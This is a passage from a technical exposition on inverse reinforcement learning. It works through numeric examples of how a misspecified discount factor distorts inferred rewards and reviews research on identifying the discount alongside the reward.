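The error can be much larger when rewards are further away. Suppose a demonstrator with a discount of 0.9 and a temperature of 1 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after ten steps, with no other choices in between. The delayed reward has a discounted value of 3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.046, so the demonstrator waits with probability 0.512.

A learner who knows that the immediate reward is 1 has one unknown, the delayed reward R. The observed frequency implies that R γ̂¹⁰ = 1.046, so the estimate is

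R = 3 (0.9 / γ̂)¹⁰.

The table shows the result for several assumed discounts. The last column is the prediction for a new choice, in which the same delayed reward arrives after only two steps.

| Assumed discount | Inferred delayed reward | P(wait), ten steps | P(wait), two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.74 | 0.512 | 0.995 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 3.00 | 0.512 | 0.807 |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.512 | 0.640 |
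| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.512 | 0.533 |

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 models the demonstrator as almost indifferent to delay, so it infers that the delayed reward is small. At a delay of two steps, it predicts that the demonstrator waits 53% of the time, but the true rate is 81%. Assuming too low a discount factor has the opposite effect.

For every γ̂, the log-likelihood is concave in R and reaches the same maximum value. At γ̂ = 0.99, its slope at the true value of 3 is −0.30, and gradient ascent moves R steadily down to 1.16. The peak is also sharper than it would be with the correct discount, because R affects the choice more when the learner discounts it less. The wrong estimate therefore looks more precise. With 1,000 observed choices, the learner would report 1.16 with a 95% margin of 0.14, while a learner with the correct discount would report about 3 with a margin of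 0.36.

The inferred reward reproduces the demonstrator's choices only with the discount used to estimate it, so correcting the discount later without re-estimating the reward doesn't help. Combining the inferred reward of 1.16 with the true discount of 0.9 lowers the predicted probability of waiting ten steps from 0.512 to 0.355.

The error also grows with the delay, because the inferred reward is the true reward multiplied by γ/γ̂ for each step of delay. If the true discount is 0.99 and we assume 0.98, the estimate of a reward 100 steps away is 2.8 times too large.

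### An unrestricted reward gives no warning

As we saw earlier, an unrestricted reward can fit the demonstrator's policy perfectly at any assumed discount below 1. The formula for compatible rewards also shows what happens to the error. One compatible reward keeps every soft value V at its true level. Substituting V into the formula with γ̂ gives

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ − γ̂) E[V(s′) | s, a].

The reward the learner infers for an action therefore includes part of the value of the next state. If γ̂ is too low, the learner overestimates the reward for actions that lead to good states, and if γ̂ is too high, it underestimates that reward.

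Even a small error in the assumed discount can matter, because values add up over many steps. A state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100 at a discount of 0.99. A learner that assumes 0.98 would add (0.99 − 0.98) × 100 = 1 to the reward for entering that state, which is as much as the state gives in one step.

Suppose the learner in the two-step example assumes γ̂ = 0.5 and knows every reward except that of action a, which is really 0. It infers a reward of 0.217 for a, which makes the fit perfect. On the swapped roads, where b leads to y, the learner predicts b with probability 0.5 instead of 0.607, because the inferred bonus for a exactly offsets b's better destination.

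More data from the original roads would not reveal the problem. The fitted model has the same distribution of trajectories as the demonstrator, so held-out choices match its predictions. The Fisher identity also holds at the wrong peak, because its proof requires only that the fitted distribution is the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that even more rewards fit the demonstrations when the learner does not fix the discount in advance.

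*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a different model of short-sightedness. A simulated person in a grid world looks only a few steps ahead, and walks to a nearby reward at the bottom because the reward at the top is too far away to be considered. A learner that assumes the person is a noisy but far-sighted planner concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In the paper's tests on random decision problems and a driving task, learners that knew the kind of irrationality inferred the reward better for some kinds than for others. Assuming a noisy, far-sighted planner instead harmed inference by more than those differences.

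### A restricted reward has to compromise

If the reward has fewer free parameters, it may not be able to make up for the wrong discount. Suppose the learner in the delay example observes choices at delays of two and ten steps equally often, and still assumes a discount of 0.99. A learner who allowed a different reward at each delay would infer 2.48 at two steps and 1.16 at ten, and would fit both choice frequencies perfectly.

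A learner that assumes the prize is the same in both cases must fit them with one number. The log-likelihood is still concave and peaks at about 1.79. The table compares the resulting predictions with the truth.

| Delay | True P(wait) | Predicted P(wait) |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 0.807 | 0.680 |
| Ten steps | 0.512 | 0.649 |

The estimate is still far from 3, but this time the poor fit is detectable. The demonstrator's choices depend strongly on the delay, while the model's hardly do. The expected log-likelihood is 0.040 per choice below that of a perfect fit, or about 4 over 100 choices.

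The warning is much weaker in the two-step example with γ̂ = 0.5, where the corresponding loss is only 0.005 per trajectory, so a learner would need several hundred trajectories to notice it. A poor fit also doesn't show that the discount is wrong, because the earlier demonstrator who plans with ordinary Q-values fits the soft-optimal model badly even when the discount is correct.

### How large can the error be?

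In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong assumptions still guarantee a usable reward. They define a behavioural model as a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The learner assumes the demonstrator follows one model, f, when it actually follows another, g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) equals the demonstrator's policy, g(R*), where R* is the true reward.

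They count the inferred reward R̂ as a success if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward R*, or, more strictly, if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that a model unaffected by potential shaping can't guarantee even the same optimal policies if its discount is wrong. The proof covers both the soft-optimal model and demonstrators who act perfectly. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state.

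That result does not distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a completely wrong one. In the same paper, Skalse and Abate guessed that the optimal policies would be similar if the two discounts were close, but left the question for later work.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to this problem with a measure of distance. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold.

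1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε, so the learner would also succeed with the correct model.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour that it considers impossible.
4. The two models differ for at least one reward.

The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards would be a poor choice here. Doubling a reward can move it a long way without changing the order of any policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance instead. To compute it, they

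- replace each reward by the smallest one that ranks policies the same way after potential shaping, or after moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average,
- scale both results to length 1, and
- take half the Euclidean distance between them.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a learner that picked a reward at random would have an error of about 0.5. A small distance limits how much true reward someone can lose by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one.

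The theorem on discounts shows that a model unaffected by potential shaping is not ε-robust to any wrong discount, for any ε below 0.5. This holds however close the true and assumed discounts are, and whichever one we use to compute the distance. The theorem again excludes only environments where actions don't affect the next state.

The delay example can be even worse. It contains only one real choice, so two rewards that each favour one option either agree completely or disagree completely. At the demonstrator's discount of 0.9, the true delayed reward is worth 1.046 now and the inferred one is worth 0.403, while the immediate reward is worth 1. The true reward therefore favours waiting and the inferred reward favours taking 1 immediately, so the distance is 1. At a discount of 0.99, both rewards favour waiting, and the distance is 0.

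By contrast, Skalse and Abate's 2022 results imply that assuming the wrong temperature does no harm by this measure, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* confirms this for demonstrators who apply a softmax to ordinary Q-values.

### What the worst case leaves out

A discount error of 0.0001 can be as bad as one of 0.1. Skalse and Abate explain why with three states. The agent starts in s₀ and can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. For any reward, we can add γ₁x to the step from s₀ to s₁ and subtract x from the step from s₁ to s₂. The two changes cancel for a planner with discount γ₁, but for a planner with discount γ₂ they change the value of the route through s₁ by (γ₁ − γ₂)x. A large enough x reverses the second planner's preference between the routes, however small the gap between the discounts.

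In practice, the size of x matters. With discounts of 0.90 and 0.89, changing the value of the route by 1 requires a bonus of 90 followed by a penalty of 100. If the real rewards are around 1, few people would take this explanation seriously, but the theorem allows it because robustness is defined over all rewards in the family, and a single bad pair violates it.

Knowing the reward of one action in each state rules out this kind of hidden pair. In the three-state problem, s₁ has only one action, so the learner would know its reward and couldn't subtract x from it. When these rewards are known and γ̂ is below 1, exactly one reward function fits the policy, and it changes smoothly with the assumed discount, so a small enough discount error causes only a small reward error. In the delay example, where the learner knows the immediate reward, assuming a discount of 0.91 instead of 0.90 gives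 an estimate of 2.69 instead of 3.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the family of rewards may avoid their negative result. Their 2022 paper gives the extreme case of a reward that is nonzero for only one transition. The discount then doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong one does no harm by that standard. Any such restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Skalse and Abate also suggest analysing a set of likely rewards that contains the true one with high probability.

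They also prove that the soft-optimal model fails their strict test if the demonstrator's policy differs from the assumed one by even an arbitrarily small amount. In the two-step example, θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 lead to "up" with probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495. These policies are nearly identical, but the rewards are at distance 1. Excluding very small rewards does not restore the guarantee if the family still contains every reward of some fixed size. Ordinary sampling error also changes the estimated policy slightly, so the discount theorem is better read as ruling out a general guarantee than as predicting the typical error.

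The discount may also have no correct value, because studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, with a reward's value falling quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Suppose the demonstrator in the delay example values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + 0.187t) of its size. After ten steps this equals 0.9¹⁰, so a learner who assumes a discount of 0.9 infers the correct reward of 3. But the learner then predicts that the demonstrator waits two steps with probability 0.81, when the true probability is 0.77. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that for such demonstrators, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

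### Discounts chosen for imitation

Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, argued that discounting makes imitation of a demonstrator too short-sighted. Many methods match how often the demonstrator visits each state and action, and weight a visit at step t by γ^t, so behaviour far in the future hardly counts. A policy that copies the first few steps well can therefore score better than one that takes longer to settle down but matches the demonstrator in the long run.

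To fix this, they give later steps more weight. In one version, the weight on step t is proportional to (t + 1)γ^t, which for γ = 0.99 rises until about step 100 and then falls. They report that MEGAN, their algorithm based on this idea, outperformed existing methods on several standard simulated control tasks.

This concerns the step weights more than the demonstrator's planning. As in the previous section, the bias therefore matters mainly when the model can't reproduce the demonstrator's policy. These weights would also meet the previous section's condition for concavity if used in a likelihood, since each is at least γ times the one before.

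*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023; final version 2025) reached a seemingly contrary conclusion, that with few demonstrations, a learner who assumes a discount below the true one can end up with a better policy.

Their explanation is overfitting. At a discount of 0, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward. As the discount rises, rewards can combine over time in more ways, and more policies become optimal for some reward. A learner with little data then has more ways to fit the demonstrations while being wrong elsewhere.

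They express the trade-off as a bound. Let the learner infer a reward using γ̂ ≤ γ, and then plan with that reward and γ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost under the true reward and discount, in the worst starting state, is at most

(γ − γ̂)R / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ̂)) + (2R / (1 − γ̂)²) √( log(|S| |Π| / 2δ) / (2N) ).

R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states and N is the number of states that the demonstrations cover. |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal at discount γ̂ for some reward with a unique best immediate action in every state. The first term is the loss from planning with too low a discount, and it is zero when γ̂ = γ. The second term is the loss from overfitting, and it grows with γ̂. If it grows fast enough, the best γ̂ is below γ.

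The bound illustrates the argument but gives almost no information about actual losses in the paper's own tasks. For a grid of 100 states with γ = 0.99 and R = 1, no policy can lose more than 100. Even with demonstrations that cover every state, |Π| = 1 (its smallest value) and δ = 0.05, the bound is at least 99.3.

The proof also has a gap. The theorem needs an error that shrinks like 1/√N, but the appendix derives a threshold that grows like √N. The argument also shows that some reward compatible with the estimated policy is close to the true one, but an algorithm may choose a different compatible reward. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and turn to experiments.

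### Four tasks and a cross-validated discount

The experiments used four kinds of grid, with nine actions per state and a 10% chance of moving at random.

| Task | States | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, −1 or 0, depending on the distance to objects of each colour |

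Xu and colleagues tested two methods on ten random environments per task. One was a version of Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, with a true discount of 0.99. The other was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a linear reward. This method has no discount, so they varied the number of steps it plans ahead, which had a true value of 20. They scored each method by counting the states in which the learned policy and the demonstrator chose different actions.

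To choose the discount without knowing the true one, they used cross-validation:

1. Put 80% of the demonstrations in a training set and 20% in a validation set.
2. Draw candidate discounts at random between 0 and the true discount.
3. Infer a reward from the training set with each candidate.
4. Keep the discount and reward whose policy makes the fewest mistakes on the validation set.

They compared the result with an "oracle" that trained on all the demonstrations and chose the discount using the correct actions in every state, including states the demonstrations never reached.

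For both methods, in all four tasks and at every amount of data, the best discount or horizon was below the true one. With limited data, the number of mistakes typically fell and then rose sharply as the discount increased. The best discount was high when there were very few demonstrations, because planning ahead helped the learner guess what to do in unseen states. It was lower with a moderate amount of data and rose again with more. Cross-validation did almost as well as the oracle and better than using the true discount.

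Overfitting may not be the only reason a lower discount helps. In the linear-programming method, Xu and colleagues set the transitions out of every undemonstrated state to zero, as if the process stopped there. This distorts the value of any path through such a state, more so at a higher discount.

In the maximum-entropy test, shorter horizons also came with more varied data, which could account for some of their advantage. For each horizon, the researchers collected new demonstrations of that length and kept the total number of demonstrated states fixed. With 200 states, for example, a learner would get 10 trajectories at a horizon of 20 but 40 at a horizon of 5, each from a new random starting state.

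### A better policy can come from a worse reward

These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's because the two groups measure different things. Xu and colleagues count mistaken actions when the learner plans with both the inferred reward and the assumed discount. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitating someone from learning their preferences, and they ask whether the inferred reward itself ranks policies correctly.

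In the delay example, a learner who assumes a discount of 0.5 infers a delayed reward of 1,071 instead of 3. At a delay of ten steps, the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's exactly, so it has no error when judged by imitation. At a delay of two steps, the same learner predicts that the demonstrator almost always waits.

The results for the linear-programming method with plentiful data support the same conclusion. The method made few mistakes at low discounts and more as the discount rose. Xu and colleagues attribute this to accurate step-by-step copying, which leaves little for planning to add. A reward that only encodes which action to take in each state, like the earlier log-probability reward, is enough for such copying, even if it transfers badly.

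When data are scarce, a wrong discount can occasionally improve the reward estimate too. With 20 choices in the delay example, the typical error in R is about 1.28 under the correct discount of 0.9, by the usual large-sample formula. Under an assumed discount of 0.92, the estimate is too low by 0.59 on average but varies less, so its typical error is about 1.19. With 1,000 choices, the typical error is 0.18 under the correct discount and 0.61 under the wrong one. The reward estimate improves here when the assumed discount is too high, whereas the policies in Xu and colleagues' experiments improved when it was too low. Choosing a discount by cross-validating its policy therefore does not necessarily estimate the demonstrator's discount.

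## Can the discount be estimated along with the reward?

In this section the learner tries to estimate the discount γ together with the reward. It can infer γ from choices in a single environment only if it already knows something about the reward, for instance that a prize gives the same reward whenever it arrives.

### A likelihood that is flat in the discount

For each trial value of γ, the learner can find the best-fitting reward and record its log-likelihood. As we saw, an unrestricted reward fits perfectly at every γ below 1, so this log-likelihood is the same for all of them. Anchoring one action in each state doesn't help, because it selects one reward for each γ and that reward still fits perfectly. Abbring and Daljord (2020) point out in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* that empirical researchers therefore usually fix the discount in advance at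 a plausible value such as 0.95.

Suppose the learner in the two-step example knows every reward except that of action a. The fit is perfect whenever the estimated reward for a equals 0.434(1 − γ), where γ is the estimated discount. The solutions therefore form a line from a discount of 0 and a reward of 0.434 to the true discount of 1 and the true reward of 0. On the swapped roads, these solutions give b a probability between 0.393 and 0.607.

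A gradient method that updates both the reward and the discount stops on such a ridge. In the earlier delay example, with a known reward of 1 now, R = 3 after ten steps and a true discount of 0.9, the fit is perfect whenever Rγ¹⁰ = 1.046. With small steps, gradient ascent from R = 2 and γ = 0.9 ends at R = 2.00 and γ = 0.937, while from R = 5 and γ = 0.9 it ends at R = 5.00 and γ = 0.855. The fit is much more sensitive to γ than to R, so the method adjusts γ and leaves the initial guess for R almost unchanged. Measuring γ in different units would change the endpoints, but they would still depend on the starting point.

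### A second delay

Now suppose the learner also sees the demonstrator choose when the delay is two steps, and knows that the delayed reward is the same in both cases. The log-odds of waiting are 1.43 at two steps and 0.046 at ten. Adding the immediate reward of 1 to each gives

Rγ² = 2.43 and Rγ¹⁰ = 1.046.

Dividing the second equation by the first leaves γ⁸ = 0.430, so γ = 0.9, and then R = 3.

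Estimating the discount makes the reward estimate a little less precise here. With 500 choices at each delay, the usual large-sample formula gives a typical error of 0.011 in γ and 0.19 in R, compared with 0.12 in R if γ were known. Both errors in R are much smaller than the error from wrongly assuming a discount of 0.99, which gave an estimate of 1.79 for R in the previous section.

The estimates depend on the immediate reward that the learner assumes. If it wrongly assumes a value of 2, the same two log-odds give γ = 0.937 and R = 3.90, again with a perfect fit. With a third delay, the learner could also estimate the immediate reward.

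For any fixed γ, the log-likelihood is concave in R, but it isn't jointly concave in R and γ. Among positive values of both, the truth is the only stationary point, because R and γ can adjust the two log-odds independently. Gradient ascent can still fail from a bad starting point. At R = −1 and γ = 0.9, the delayed reward acts as a punishment in the model, so the predicted probability of waiting is too low. Raising R and lowering γ both improve the fit, and with small steps γ approaches zero while R is still negative. The delayed reward then has no effect on the predictions, and the predicted probability of waiting is 0.269 at both delays. This is a false maximum, since any increase in γ makes the fit worse when R is negative. The learner can avoid it by fitting R separately at many trial discounts and keeping the best pair.

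### Two situations with the same reward

Abbring and Daljord study the general version of this idea. They assume that some action K, the reference action, has a reward of zero in every state, and that the learner knows of two situations with equal immediate rewards:

r(s₁, k) = r(s₂, l).

Under an exclusion restriction, moving from one situation to another may change what the demonstrator expects later, but not the reward now. One example is a loyalty scheme at a petrol station. A customer close to earning a gift gets the same fuel at the same price as one who has just joined. If customers buy more often as the gift gets nearer, they must be looking ahead, and the size of the increase gives information about their discount.

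To turn the restriction into an equation for γ, start with the soft values. With the temperature set to 1, V(s) exceeds the soft Q-value of the reference action by m(s) = −log π(K | s), which the learner can estimate from the choices. Since K earns nothing, its Q-value is γ times the expected soft value of the next state. Substituting repeatedly gives

v_γ(s) = E[ m(s₀) + γ m(s₁) + γ² m(s₂) + … ],

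where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the demonstrator would pass through from s if it always took K. The reward of any other action is then

r_γ(s, k) = log( π(k | s) / π(K | s) ) − γ ( E[v_γ(s′) | s, k] − E[v_γ(s′) | s, K] ).

For each trial γ, the learner can compute the reward in both situations and check whether the two are equal. Setting them equal gives the moment condition, an equation whose only unknown is γ.

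The solutions are isolated points, because the difference between the two computed rewards is a power series in γ that converges between −1 and 1, and such a function has isolated zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Abbring and Daljord rule out that exception by requiring that the two situations differ either in their log-odds or in how the choice of action affects the expected value of m at the next step. There are then finitely many solutions below any bound less than 1, such as 0.99, but there may be more than one.

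### Data that fit two discounts

Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions. The demonstrator takes the non-reference action with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 in the three states. From state 1 this action leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and from state 2 with probabilities 0, 0.25 and 0.75. In states 1 and 2, the reference action keeps the demonstrator in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state 3. From state 3 it always leads to state 2. The learner knows that the non-reference action has the same reward in states 1 and 2. Applying the formula above to these numbers gives the following rewards.

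| Trial discount | Inferred reward in state 1 | Inferred reward in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The rewards agree at γ = 0.34 and again at γ = 0.95. An impatient demonstrator who gives little weight to a large difference in future value behaves just like a patient one who gives more weight to a smaller difference. This difference changes with γ because the inferred values depend on γ.

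The likelihood under this restriction therefore has two global maxima. A method that updates the reward and discount together will end at one of them if it converges to a perfect fit, but the learner cannot determine whether it is the right one from the fit or from more data from the same environment. At a discount of 0.75, the two rewards differ by only 0.03, and a change of that size in the log-odds moves a choice probability by less than one percentage point. With limited data, the likelihood is therefore almost flat for discounts from 0.34 to 0.95, and an optimiser may stop anywhere in that range. Since the moment condition has only one unknown, it is safer to compute it across the whole range of γ and list every solution.

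A second pair of situations with equal rewards gives a second equation. The true discount solves both equations, while a false solution to one usually doesn't solve the other. If no discount solves both, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong, so these restrictions are also testable.

If taking K for ρ steps in a row erases the effect of the choice before it, the moment condition is a polynomial in γ of degree at most ρ, so it has at most ρ solutions. In Rust's bus problem, a replacement resets the mileage to zero, so the condition is linear in γ. The learner would need two mileages at which running the bus costs the same, and the solution is unique if the expected next value of m differs between them. Abbring and Daljord call the equal-cost assumption questionable for Zurcher's buses.

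An older restriction by Magnac and Thesmar (2002) always leads to a linear equation, and gives a discount of 0.31 for the three-state data. But it equates a difference in value between two particular sequences of choices, and that difference depends on unknown future values as well as immediate rewards. Abbring and Daljord argue that researchers can rarely check such an assumption, and that some applied papers cite Magnac and Thesmar's uniqueness result while assuming only equal immediate rewards.

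### Taking an option away

Schneider (2020), in *Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, gets a unique discount from a different kind of variation. Two states have the same rewards and transitions for two actions, but different chances that an option will be unavailable at the next step.

In the two-step example, suppose that on some days the demonstrator knows from the start that "up" will be closed. The closure lowers the soft value of y from 1.127 to −1, a loss of 2.127. The learner can calculate this loss without knowing any reward, because it equals −log P(down) on the days when both actions are open. The closure also lowers the log-odds of a over b by γ times the loss, from 0.434 to −1.693 for a demonstrator with a discount of 1. Dividing the observed fall in log-odds by 2.127 gives γ. The rewards for a and b cancel because they are the same on both kinds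 of day, so the learner needs no anchor.

Schneider's general formula is the same ratio, with expected losses weighted by the probability of each restriction. For the bus data, he imagines strikes that sometimes delay the delivery of a new engine, so that Zurcher can't replace engines in two consecutive periods. The method requires that the demonstrator know about the restriction in advance and that the strike change nothing else, such as the cost of a repair.

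### Two demonstrators with known discounts

The theorem of Cao and colleagues on two environments also covers two demonstrators who share a reward but have different, known discounts. Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if the transitions meet a condition.

To see what the condition requires, suppose two rewards both fit both demonstrators. The difference between the rewards must then be a form of potential shaping at each discount, so there are potentials w and w̃ with

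w(s) − γ₁ E[w(s′) | s, a] = w̃(s) − γ₂ E[w̃(s′) | s, a]

for every state and action. Cao and colleagues require that this equation hold only when at least one potential is constant. The left side minus the right side has to be zero for every action, so the expected next value of γ₁w − γ₂w̃ can't depend on the action. If the actions have sufficiently varied effects, only a constant function has this property. Then γ₁w − γ₂w̃ is constant, the equation makes w − w̃ constant too, and because the discounts differ, both potentials must be constant.

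In the two-step example, let the second demonstrator have a discount of 0.5. Its log-odds of a over b are 0.217, compared with 0.434 for the first. Writing Δr for the difference in reward between a and b, and ΔV for the difference in soft value between y and z, the learner has

Δr + ΔV = 0.434 and Δr + 0.5 ΔV = 0.217.

The solution, ΔV = 0.434 and Δr = 0, is correct. The calculation divides by the gap between the discounts, so discounts of 1 and 0.95 would multiply sampling errors in the log-odds difference by 20.

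It also relies on the discounts being right. If the learner uses 0.8 as the second demonstrator's discount, the equations give ΔV = 1.084 and Δr = −0.651. The learner still fits both demonstrators' choices perfectly, but on the swapped roads it predicts that the first one picks b with probability 0.850 instead of 0.607. More demonstrators wouldn't expose the mistake, because in this example each one adds one equation and one unknown discount.

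### Several demonstrators with unknown discounts

Yao and colleagues study the case where the learner knows none of the discounts. Their example is an intensive care unit, where some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. The doctors may want the same thing for their patients and differ only in how much weight they give to later outcomes.

Yao and colleagues assume that the shared reward depends only on the state the demonstrator enters. Once the learner fixes a trial discount for each demonstrator, the observed policies give one linear equation per demonstrator, state and action. With K demonstrators, n states and k actions, there are Knk equations and (K + 1)n unknowns, namely the reward and one value function per demonstrator. The surplus of equations over unknowns grows with K, so wrong discounts should become harder to reconcile with the observed policies.

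They tested this in three small problems by trying discounts in steps of 0.01.

- In the toy problem, the demonstrator can go for a reward of 10 at once, or first try for an extra reward of 6 or 7 with a greater risk of delay.
- In the big-small grid, a reward of 2 lies in one corner and a reward of 20 in another, and each step costs 2.
- In the cliff grid, the demonstrator walks towards a reward of 20 and loses 10 if it falls.

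With three demonstrators, only the true discounts allowed a perfect fit in each problem. With two demonstrators in the toy problem, every pair of different discounts that Yao and colleagues tried allowed a perfect fit with some reward. They then used these rewards to plan in 100 altered versions of the problem, with random transitions and discounts. For about 40% of the rewards, the resulting policies lost more than half of the achievable value on average.

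### Why they did not maximise the likelihood

The obvious approach would be to maximise the likelihood over the reward and all the discounts. Yao and colleagues show that this can fail for the discounted likelihood. The log-probabilities are negative, so lowering γ shrinks the penalty for later choices and can raise the total even when the model fits worse. (The proof in their appendix ends with the opposite sign for this slope, but the conclusion that the truth isn't a stationary point holds.)

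The effect is large in the two-step example. At the true values, θ = 1 and γ = 1, the log-likelihood is −1.164. At γ = 0 the second choice has no weight and the log-likelihood rises to −0.693, so the learner would estimate that the demonstrator ignores the future.

The weights cause the problem, not maximum likelihood itself. If the weights stay fixed while γ varies in the planning model, the true reward and discount are a global maximum by the earlier argument. With equal weights in the two-step example, the highest log-likelihood at γ = 0 is −1.187, below the −1.164 at the true values. The true values are then the only global maximum, since the second choice determines θ and the first determines γ. This works because the learner knows that a and b earn the same reward, which is an exclusion restriction.

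### Searching over discounts

Yao and colleagues instead built two algorithms in which an inner step solves for the reward at fixed discounts and an outer step searches over the discounts.

The first algorithm assumes that the demonstrators are perfectly optimal. Its inner step extends Ng and Russell's large-margin linear program. Adding up the margins of all demonstrators failed in the toy problem, because it gave a discount of 1 to two demonstrators who behaved differently and so can't have the same discount. The inner step instead finds the states and actions where a strict preference is possible, then maximises the smallest margin among them.

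The second algorithm assumes soft-optimal demonstrators. For fixed discounts, it runs the likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues and checks whether a single reward makes the model match every demonstrator's discounted feature totals. If the mismatch is small, it scores the discounts by the entropy of the fitted policies. Otherwise it scores them by minus the mismatch, which moves the search towards discounts that fit.

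Neither score is concave in the discounts, and every evaluation requires solving an inverse problem. With three demonstrators, a grid with steps of 0.01 would need about a million evaluations. Yao and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores found so far and uses it to choose the next discounts to try. In the toy problem, the first algorithm reached its best score within 100 rounds and the second within 50.

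Both algorithms put the discounts in the right order in every problem, but the values were often wrong. In the toy problem, the second algorithm estimated 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 when the true discounts were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. Only the true discounts allow an exact fit there, but the algorithm accepts any match within a tolerance, so it can return quite different values. In the altered toy problems, planning with the second algorithm's learned reward lost 21% of the achievable value, compared with 0.9% for the first algorithm's. Both lost about 4% on the big-small grid and nothing on the cliff grid. A low loss doesn't mean that the learned reward or the discounts are accurate.

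### Current practice

In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust say that researchers often treat the discount as known, though some estimate it with the other parameters. They say Abbring and Daljord showed that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount, and that Yao and colleagues showed that both discounts and rewards can be identified from demonstrators with different planning horizons. Both descriptions overstate the results. Abbring and Daljord generally narrow the discount to a set of isolated values and prove uniqueness only in special cases. Yao and colleagues rely on grid searches in three small problems and leave to future work the general question of when the reward is identifiable.

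Even a solution that is unique in theory can be hard to estimate. Rust's evidence against a discount of 0 was weak, even though his bus model strongly restricted the reward by giving running costs a simple functional form.

The results also assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator's choices vary at random. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if the distribution of unobserved factors can be almost anything, choices carry no information about the discount. In the two-delay example, if the learner knows only that the demonstrator chooses a more valuable option more often, the waiting frequencies of 81% and 51% are compatible with any discount between 0 and 1.

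### If people do not discount exponentially

Abbring and Daljord note that data often reject exponential discounting in favour of present bias, an extra preference for rewards that arrive immediately.

With only two delays, the learner can't tell whether the demonstrator discounts exponentially. The hyperbolic demonstrator from the previous section values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + 0.187t) of its size. If the delayed reward is again 3, the two log-odds of waiting are now 1.18 and 0.045. A learner who assumes exponential discounting infers γ = 0.912 and R = 2.62, and fits both choices perfectly. A third delay of 20 steps would expose the error, because the fitted model predicts a 0.36 probability of waiting and the true probability is 0.41. The learner could then estimate the shape of the discounting too, but each extra parameter needs another delay or another restriction.

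In problems with several steps, a hyperbolic demonstrator can also change its mind as time passes. This one prefers a reward of 1.6 now to a reward of 3 after five steps. Ten steps earlier, it would have valued the 1.6 at 0.56 and the 3 at 0.79, and so preferred the 3. The model must therefore specify whether the demonstrator foresees such reversals when it plans, since that changes the value of every earlier choice. Fang and Wang (2015) proposed exclusion restrictions for demonstrators who only partly foresee their reversals, and claimed that these restrictions generally determine the discounting parameters. Abbring and Daljord dispute that claim, and Schneider also regards the restriction as insufficient.
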